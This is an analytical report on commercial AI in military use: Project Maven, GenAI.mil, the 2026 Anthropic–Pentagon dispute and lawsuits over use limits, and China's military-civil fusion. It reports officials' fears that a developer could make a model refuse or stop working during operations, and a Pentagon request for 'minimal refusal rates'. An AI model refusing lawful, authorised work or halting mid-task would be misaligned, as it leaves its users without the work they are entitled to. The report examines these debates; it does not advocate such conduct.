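Maven's software was in use in Somalia by the end of 2017, about eight months after Work's memorandum. An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from military users, but Manson later found that the special operators in Somalia had disconnected the software. It examined each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off and distracted them. Maven sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside the operators, and they began to find it useful. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage.

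### Google's withdrawal

*Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 saying that the company "should not be in the business of war". The letter eventually drew more than 4,600 signatures, and at least 13 employees resigned, according to Firstpost. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons.

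The military kept using Google's algorithms after Google withdrew. Kraus writes that they supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and that a different company then maintained them for Maven. That arrangement ended in early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its Maven work. Data Center Dynamics reports that Microsoft began work related to Maven in 2019 and Amazon in 2020, for about $30 million and $20 million respectively.

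Cukor had also hoped that Google would build Maven's user interface, a kind of Google Earth for war. After Google left, he took the idea to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan. Palantir developed a pilot over six months in competition with other firms, and its version largely won. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the project told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life". But in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson questions the common claim that Palantir took over from Google, because public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft continued to do for Maven.

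Google's decision therefore affected who supplied Maven more than whether the Pentagon got its software. It may also have delayed the project. One member of the Maven team claimed that ten Afghan civilians killed by a US drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the technology. He was defending his own project, and nobody can say how good the software would have been by then. Tech Inquiry, a group that tracks technology contracts, concludes that defence and intelligence officials "dramatically overreacted" to Google's exit, and notes that the company kept supporting the Pentagon's cloud computing and cybersecurity.

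Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. About a thousand people signed a letter of protest this time, but Google did not back down, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). A former employee who had resigned over Maven blamed the protest's failure on layoffs, which made staff more cautious, and on Google's closure of many internal mailing lists, which made it harder to organise. Rivals had replaced Google after it refused in 2018, and in 2026 Google could defend its agreement by pointing out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

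### The Maven Smart System

Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply data in one display. In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for choosing targets. From 2022 the corps used it to pass possible targets to Ukraine, as many as 267 on one day. The system later included large language models, among them Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon replaced after a dispute with the company.

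The Pentagon then spent much more on the Maven Smart System. A five-year contract in May 2024 was meant to give thousands of users at five of the military's main commands access to it (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the planned spending to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times the original sum (Toh and Ayoub 2026, *The Business of Military AI*). An official said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The increase followed the start of the US war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give accounts to authorised staff (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

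Over five years, $1.3 billion comes to about $260 million a year. That could help revive a company like Palantir, but it is less than a thousandth of what large US cloud companies spent on infrastructure in 2025.

### The January 2026 memorandum

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, set out its plan to become an "AI-first" fighting force in a memorandum of 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". He planned to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors were putting into AI. He also wanted the armed forces to copy AI companies by having small teams compete, and he told officials to rank AI projects by speed and impact.

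Hegseth's account fits the view that commercial competition drives military capability. In the memorandum, he also ordered officials to arrange with suppliers for the military to be using the latest models within 30 days of their public release, a goal he called model parity. Suppliers' ability to do this would be a "primary procurement criterion" when the Pentagon bought AI.

The 30 days begin when a model becomes public, so the rule does not directly penalise a firm for spending longer on safety tests before release. It rewards firms that can get a new model through military security checks quickly, which is easier if the military version is almost the same as the commercial one. But the Pentagon also wants suppliers to stay at the frontier. Emil Michael, its research chief, told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, partly because that model might not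 have "kept up with the frontier" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A firm that held back its best model for safety reasons could therefore lose military business to a rival, just as it could lose commercial customers.

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what its developers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and he may have meant agreement between offices, since the passage is about the pace of adoption. He did not estimate either risk. Which risk is greater probably depends on the task, since a mistake in a travel form does much less harm than a mistake about a target.

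In the memorandum, Hegseth put this preference for speed into practice by listing testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate and creating a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has also sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. With a new model due in service after 30 days, the remaining testers have little time to find faults that the developer missed.

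Fear of falling behind can also be used to argue against slowing down commercial AI. In September 2026, the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's main attempt at model parity is GenAI.mil, a website where military staff, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. At the start of 2025, only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, mostly what one official called "homebrew" models from places such as the Air Force's research laboratory.

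The most detailed figures come from CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), an essay by Joshua Marcuse. He is director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, which helped set up GenAI.mil, so he has an interest in its success. Marcuse writes that the site opened 54 days after the order to build it. By August 2026 it had 1.7 million active users, who had created 100,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

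Pentagon officials have given similar numbers, so the total does not depend on Marcuse alone. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million users in early July. But when James Mazol, a senior research official, repeated the figure in September, he said that 1.7 million people "have used" the site. He said about half a million used generative AI almost every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham reported more than two million users in a single week. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the site, so both figures can be right only if Mazol's was out of date. That is plausible because it had barely changed since July.

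Marcuse's best evidence for model parity is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released to the public and the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok reached the portal only on 31 August, although the Pentagon had said in December 2025 that they would soon join Gemini there. ChatGPT first went through months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). A firm already on the portal can apparently update its model quickly, while a new supplier may need most of a year to get in.

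The delay between commercial and military AI therefore depends on which two events one compares.

| Technology | Starting point | Military milestone | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object detection | Maven founded, April 2017 | First use in Somalia, late 2017 | About 8 months |
| Object detection | Maven founded, April 2017 | Frequent use in support of Ukraine, May 2022 | About 5 years |
| Chatbots | Public release, late 2022 | GenAI.mil opens, December 2025 | About 3 years |
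| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Site opens, December 2025 | ChatGPT added, August 2026 | Almost 9 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Public release, 19 May 2026 | Same model on GenAI.mil, 19 May 2026 | None |

### From access to capability

GenAI.mil has so far mostly given users access to AI models, rather than giving forces military capability, meaning the ability to do new things in operations or to do existing ones faster or more accurately. The site offers ChatGPT and Grok for unclassified work, including planning and administration, and officials have used it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Mazol said the Pentagon would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks.

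Even for office work, a current model may not be enough. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other software or an email inbox, or build agents with it. The time comparison is one anonymous person's estimate, and other users have built agents on the site. But the limits the official described are a believable explanation for the gap, because people must do much of the work by hand when a model cannot reach their files and email.

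There is more evidence of operational effect for the Maven Smart System, which soldiers have spent years adjusting as they use it. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system with technology companies in a series of exercises. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the corps matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The corps needed only 20 soldiers, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. This comparison probably overstates the saving in staff because it sets an exercise against a real war.

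The 2026 war with Iran was a larger test. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls ten times what was possible before Maven existed. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Central Command, which ran the campaign, said work that used to take hours or days sometimes took seconds with AI.

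These figures suggest that Maven made targeting faster, but they do not show by how much. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and orders, and nobody has published a comparison with a similar campaign fought without the software. Manson told Hendrix that the thousand strikes on the first day were not necessarily the result of AI. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Toh and Ayoub write that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

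Speed and the number of targets struck are also poor measures of accuracy. In earlier tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. People still make the final decision to strike, but one officer described approving the software's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to media reports, the targets in the first 24 hours in Iran included a school in a former military building. Iran said the attack killed 168 children.

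Manson pointed out in April that the United States had struck about 12,000 targets without achieving its war aims. Stanley praised Maven's speed but doubted that the military's supply chains could sustain such a campaign for months or years.

Computing power is another limit, and military demand for it could slow commercial AI. Mazol said the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, so it has asked Congress to pay for secure ones of its own. Marcuse would prefer the Pentagon to find secure ways to use commercial data centres, which would also benefit his employer. He acknowledges that the military increasingly competes with the rest of the economy for chips, power and data-centre space.

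## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over use limits

The Pentagon's effort to quickly field commercial models brought it into conflict with Anthropic over use limits, a developer's rules against certain uses of its model. Anthropic supplied its model Claude on condition that the armed forces did not use it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon told the company to drop both conditions. Anthropic refused, so the government cancelled its contracts and tried to stop defence contractors from doing business with it. Other developers were ready to take over the work, which made the two limits much harder to defend.

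### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed separate contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototype AI tools. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, which the news site obtained by suing the government. The prototypes covered uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and became the basis of the AI tools the military now runs on its classified networks.

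All four firms also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. They would brief officials on their models' performance, forecast the risks of future models and take part in simulated crises. In return they could receive test datasets for military tasks, along with briefings on operations and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". One stated aim was the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that firms have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products.

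Under these terms, military work could improve commercial models through data and expertise as well as money. A developer that learns from a military test where its model fails can correct the same weakness in the version it sells to businesses. China's facial-recognition firms appear to have gained from government data in a similar way. But the contracts only establish what the developers could receive, and there is no public evidence that any of it improved a commercial model.

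### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had special versions called Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, describes how the company restricted these versions. For the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trained the model to follow human values and intentions, ran software that could detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and required customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software could not interrupt the model. It only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see.

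The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use, so it had to trust the Pentagon to comply.

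The limits were also narrow. The Intercept reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike that hit an Iranian school. He also said this use would not have broken Anthropic's rules, which allowed Claude to help people choose targets as long as people made the decision to strike.

The Pentagon had not previously treated these limits as a danger. While they were in force, its security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and then cleared it for top-secret work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the Pentagon's records from before March 2026.

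### From negotiation to blacklisting

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models. The Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to allow "all lawful uses". In the 9 January 2026 memorandum that set the goal of model parity, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services.

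Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. For three months Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows practices that existing law "was not written to address". Rules written when analysts had to read records one at a time may do little to limit a model that can combine millions of them. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

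Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of government systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence, and take Claude without the limits.

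Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company, even activity unrelated to defence. He made the formal determination on 3 March. Michael had written the memorandum justifying it, yet on the morning of 4 March he told Amodei in a message about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

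### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the laws governing the military, which dates from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies to "any person" and to a wider range of conduct. Congress required challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco.

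| | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: designation blocked | 8 April: designation left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation set aside | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government appealed the March ruling | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

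In March, Lin also blocked Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully choosing another supplier. In August, she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk.

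Lin relied heavily on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before deploying it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

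The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the war with Iran. In April, it declined to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The court's main decision came on 25 September in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A company could therefore be a supply-chain risk even if it meant well.

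The majority's reasoning depended on the verbs "manipulate" and "deny". The law covers attempts to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function, among other effects. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On this reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse a military task may have manipulated the model to deny a function. CCIA supported Anthropic in court and calls the precedent troubling.

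Anthropic told the court that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes every new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This part of the reasoning follows from how quickly commercial competition produces new models. A military that wants each new model within weeks has to keep trusting the developer, whereas if it kept one model for ten years, it could test it thoroughly and stop depending on its maker.

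The two courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. The majority in Washington concluded that he had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Michael's memorandum supports both explanations, since he wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose again when it went to the press. Lin's view also has some support from government lawyers, who told her that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. This suggests that signing the clause would not have removed the risk they described. However, Hegseth had said he would impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted the clause.

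Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and that Congress was concerned with deliberate, deceptive subversion, not with a contractor openly enforcing the terms of its contract. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a designation. This warning is the part of her dissent that matters most for safety, because the ruling could apply to any supplier whose limits the Pentagon considers too strict.

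In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, but three is a small number to base a prediction on. The designation under the 2018 law stays in force until a court rules otherwise.

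### What rivals accepted

OpenAI finalised an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline and hours before the war with Iran began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". The amended contract provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including in the commands that run operations.

OpenAI says its signed agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, those restrictions go beyond what Anthropic had asked for. If they only repeat existing law, the Pentagon gave up nothing by agreeing to them. If they go further, the Pentagon gave OpenAI roughly what it had refused Anthropic, and the dispute was less about the limits than about the company. The Pentagon redacted an entire section on "System Oversight" that might help settle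 the question. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's customer.

The Pentagon also wanted the model to refuse fewer requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document that called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon made the request. Training a model to refuse less would remove a technical protection, in addition to the contractual protection that an any-lawful-use clause removes.

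Google and xAI accepted lawful-use terms too, but The Intercept was still waiting in September for their contracts covering classified networks. In May the Pentagon announced a larger group of suppliers for those networks. The German broadcaster DW listed seven, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle, quotes the announcement's phrase "lawful operational use", and presumes that the others accepted the same terms as OpenAI. The terms may differ in detail, since the Daily Herald reported that one supplier said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

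Competition weakened Anthropic's position. When one supplier refuses a customer's terms, the customer loses only the difference between that supplier's product and the next best one. Hegseth thought highly of Claude, but he could do without it because three other frontier developers were already under contract. If all four had insisted on the same two limits, he would have had no comparable American model to turn to. Even then, the limits might not have survived, since he had also threatened to compel Anthropic to provide Claude and could have threatened the others in the same way.

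Employees of two rival companies, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Both companies kept their Pentagon agreements, whereas Google had given one up after staff protests in 2018.

### Replacing Claude

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September. The military kept using Claude in the meantime. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command, which ran the campaign against Iran, used it for tasks including identifying targets. In September the Pentagon's technology chief said that about 90 per cent of the classified AI workload had moved to other models and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). By early October the Pentagon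 said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System, its main targeting software.

The replacement took about seven months, which is quick for a military that needed almost nine months to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, but too slow for a commander who loses a tool during a war. Anthropic argued that the government contradicted itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to supply it for up to six more months. A gradual withdrawal does not prove bad faith, though, because a customer may distrust a supplier and still be unable to stop using its product immediately.

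The government's continued interest in Anthropic after labelling it a danger is harder to explain. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials the same month. Mythos was apparently capable enough to keep the government interested. Such a model gives its developer some bargaining power, but only while it is clearly better than competitors' models at something the government needs.

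In June, President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that extended the government's position to all vendors. Constantin reports that it requires them to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that military personnel depend on. Unlike the any-lawful-use clause, which covers the Pentagon's use of a model, this rule limits what the supplier may do to it after delivery. The rule would have changed little for the versions of Claude already on military systems, which Anthropic could not alter anyway. It matters more to a firm that runs a model on its own computers and could switch it off.

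The rule could also slow down safety work. If a developer found a serious fault in a model that troops were using, it might need permission before correcting or withdrawing it. An exception for urgent repairs would reduce this problem. Because the rule stops every vendor from intervening freely, a company that keeps the power to intervene can no longer lose business to one that gives it up.

### The government's case

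The government mainly argues that a technology company's executives have no mandate to decide what the military may do. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what those forces may lawfully do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". If every supplier imposed its own rules, soldiers might have to follow several private policies at once, and any of them could change when a company's management did.

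The other argument concerns reliability in wartime. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, which could be unworkable during an attack. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that this raised concerns that the company might make its software stop working. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas took the danger seriously, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

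Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a narrower version of this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier making itself essential to a mission and then keeping control over lawful uses, arguing that commanders cannot base plans on a tool that might be unavailable.

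Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department had no interest in either use Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, but the Pentagon objected to letting a supplier set them at all.

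### Anthropic's case

Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Before the designation, he had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude that its executive had asked about. He argued that developers know how their models fail. Similarly, an engineer who thinks a bridge is unsafe for tanks has a reason to say so and to refuse to certify it, even if driving a tank across it would be legal.

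Anthropic also doubted that limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses was a sufficient safeguard. Existing law might permit forms of surveillance that legislators never considered because they were impractical before AI. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that the department can revise without a vote in Congress. A supplier that agrees to every lawful use therefore agrees to future uses that nobody has described.

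Anthropic also argued that a company should be able to refuse a contract without being treated as an enemy. It had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and the Pentagon could have ended the disagreement by simply doing so. Lin thought the government's threats undermined its case, since Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security a few days before he declared it a threat.

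Both sides accept that Anthropic could decline to sell and that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. They disagree about whether the government may punish a refusal and how dangerous a contractual limit is. The evidence that Anthropic could have switched Claude off during a war is weak. The concern about future versions is more reasonable, because a developer could train its next model to be less useful to the military, and tests might not reveal it. But every frontier developer poses this risk, and the usual protection is to have several suppliers, which the Pentagon had by May.

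### Contract values and company revenue

The direct value of the Pentagon contract was small. Anthropic's agreement was for up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. In court the company said that losing all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the contract was worth at most a twentieth of the revenue at risk, and an even smaller share of its total revenue. The sum was almost negligible for Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, some 3,500 times the contract's yearly ceiling.

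Contracts of this size probably did not fund enough research to speed up the development of frontier models. They are also too small to explain why OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, unless the companies expected much larger orders later or feared the consequences of refusing. The value of those later orders is unknown. The Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying when it announced the May agreements, and some of the companies had yet to sign formal contracts, according to the Miami Herald.

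The government could hurt Anthropic financially mainly through its other customers. Hegseth's order to contractors would have forced companies to choose between selling to the military and buying from Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Anthropic expected to lose between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients if the full restrictions stood. These are the company's estimates, made in support of its lawsuit, but the government did not dispute that contractors had begun to reconsider using Claude.

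Investors apparently remained interested in Anthropic. In September, while the Pentagon still excluded the company, Reuters described its planned initial public offering as highly anticipated. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation ahead of the offering.

A frontier developer can probably do without the Pentagon as a customer. Investors' interest in Anthropic does not show that a developer could also survive the wider boycott that Hegseth announced in February. Lin blocked that order within a month and struck it down in August, so investors were assessing a company that could still sell to defence contractors for their civilian work, and to everyone else.

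## Civilian AI in the Chinese military

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can often get leading Chinese AI models without a contract, because several developers publish open-weight models that anyone can download. The Pentagon needed a contract to get Claude, which allowed Anthropic to try to limit how the Pentagon used it. Chinese leaders have also spent decades trying to draw civilian companies and universities into military work. There is good public evidence that the PLA wants commercial AI and buys some of it, but much less evidence about what its forces use in operations.

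### Military-civil fusion

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, partly to help the economy. Later leaders wanted more technology to move from the civilian economy to the military. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of his defence policy. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) write that Beijing wants the PLA to draw on the technology of the whole economy and civilian firms to compete with China's inefficient arms makers.

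In 2017 the Communist Party created a central commission under Xi to direct its policy of military-civil fusion. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that do research with the PLA. Provincial governments invest in promising suppliers, and Beijing's technology district has an industrial park for military-civil fusion. Officials have opened more military contracts to civilian bidders. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that subsidies and tax incentives encourage technology firms to adapt their products for military use.

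These incentives can make even a small contract worth winning. A firm that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid for secret ones, which can be more profitable than civilian sales because fewer firms compete for them.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, is close to the kind of company the policy's planners wanted. It received large investments from two regional governments and sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. It was one of the first companies outside state ownership known to have supplied the PLA with a complete weapon system. But Tengden's founder had been deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute, where he helped design fighters. The company owes at least as much to skilled people leaving the arms industry as to civilian technology.

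Fusion has worked less well than its promoters hoped. McFaul and colleagues call the procurement reforms a mixed success, because private firms still face high barriers and state companies remain protected from competition, especially for major weapons. The policy also gives the PLA less power over Chinese companies than some foreign critics fear. If the PLA could take whatever it liked from any company, Beijing would have less reason to offer subsidies and tax breaks. Chinese officials now use the term less often in public, though their goals seem unchanged.

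### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They found 1,560 winners and studied the 338 that had won at least twice. They counted a company as state-owned if it described itself that way, and called the other companies "nontraditional vendors".

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Share of contracts | Disclosed value ($ million) | Share of value |
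| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | 26% | 242.9 | 63% |
| Other companies | 243 | 764 | 48% | 100.8 | 26% |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | 26% | 43.4 | 11% |

The contract count for state-owned companies is an estimate. Their contracts with a published value averaged $747,340, which implies about 325 such contracts. The other 21 per cent of their contracts had no published value. The shares are calculated from the table's totals.

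Private companies won almost half the contracts but only about a quarter of the money. Their average contract was worth about $170,000, less than a quarter of the average for state-owned companies. The largest state-owned winner, the electronics group CETC, won 90 contracts. Only one private company, iFlytek Digital, won at least 20, including contracts for speech translation and a decision-support system.

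The private share may be overstated, because ownership in China is often hard to trace. iFlytek Digital was part of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and its new owners still had ties to iFlytek executives. Many of the other firms almost certainly have informal ties to the state. The Seven Sons and the Chinese Academy of Sciences won almost half of the contracts in their category, but universities that do not specialise in defence also won some, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong University and seven for Tsinghua University.

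Each type of supplier won a little over 60 per cent of the contracts for which it was listed as a bidder. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign that state companies face real competition. The evidence is weak because each notice lists at most the top three bidders, which leaves out any other losing firms.

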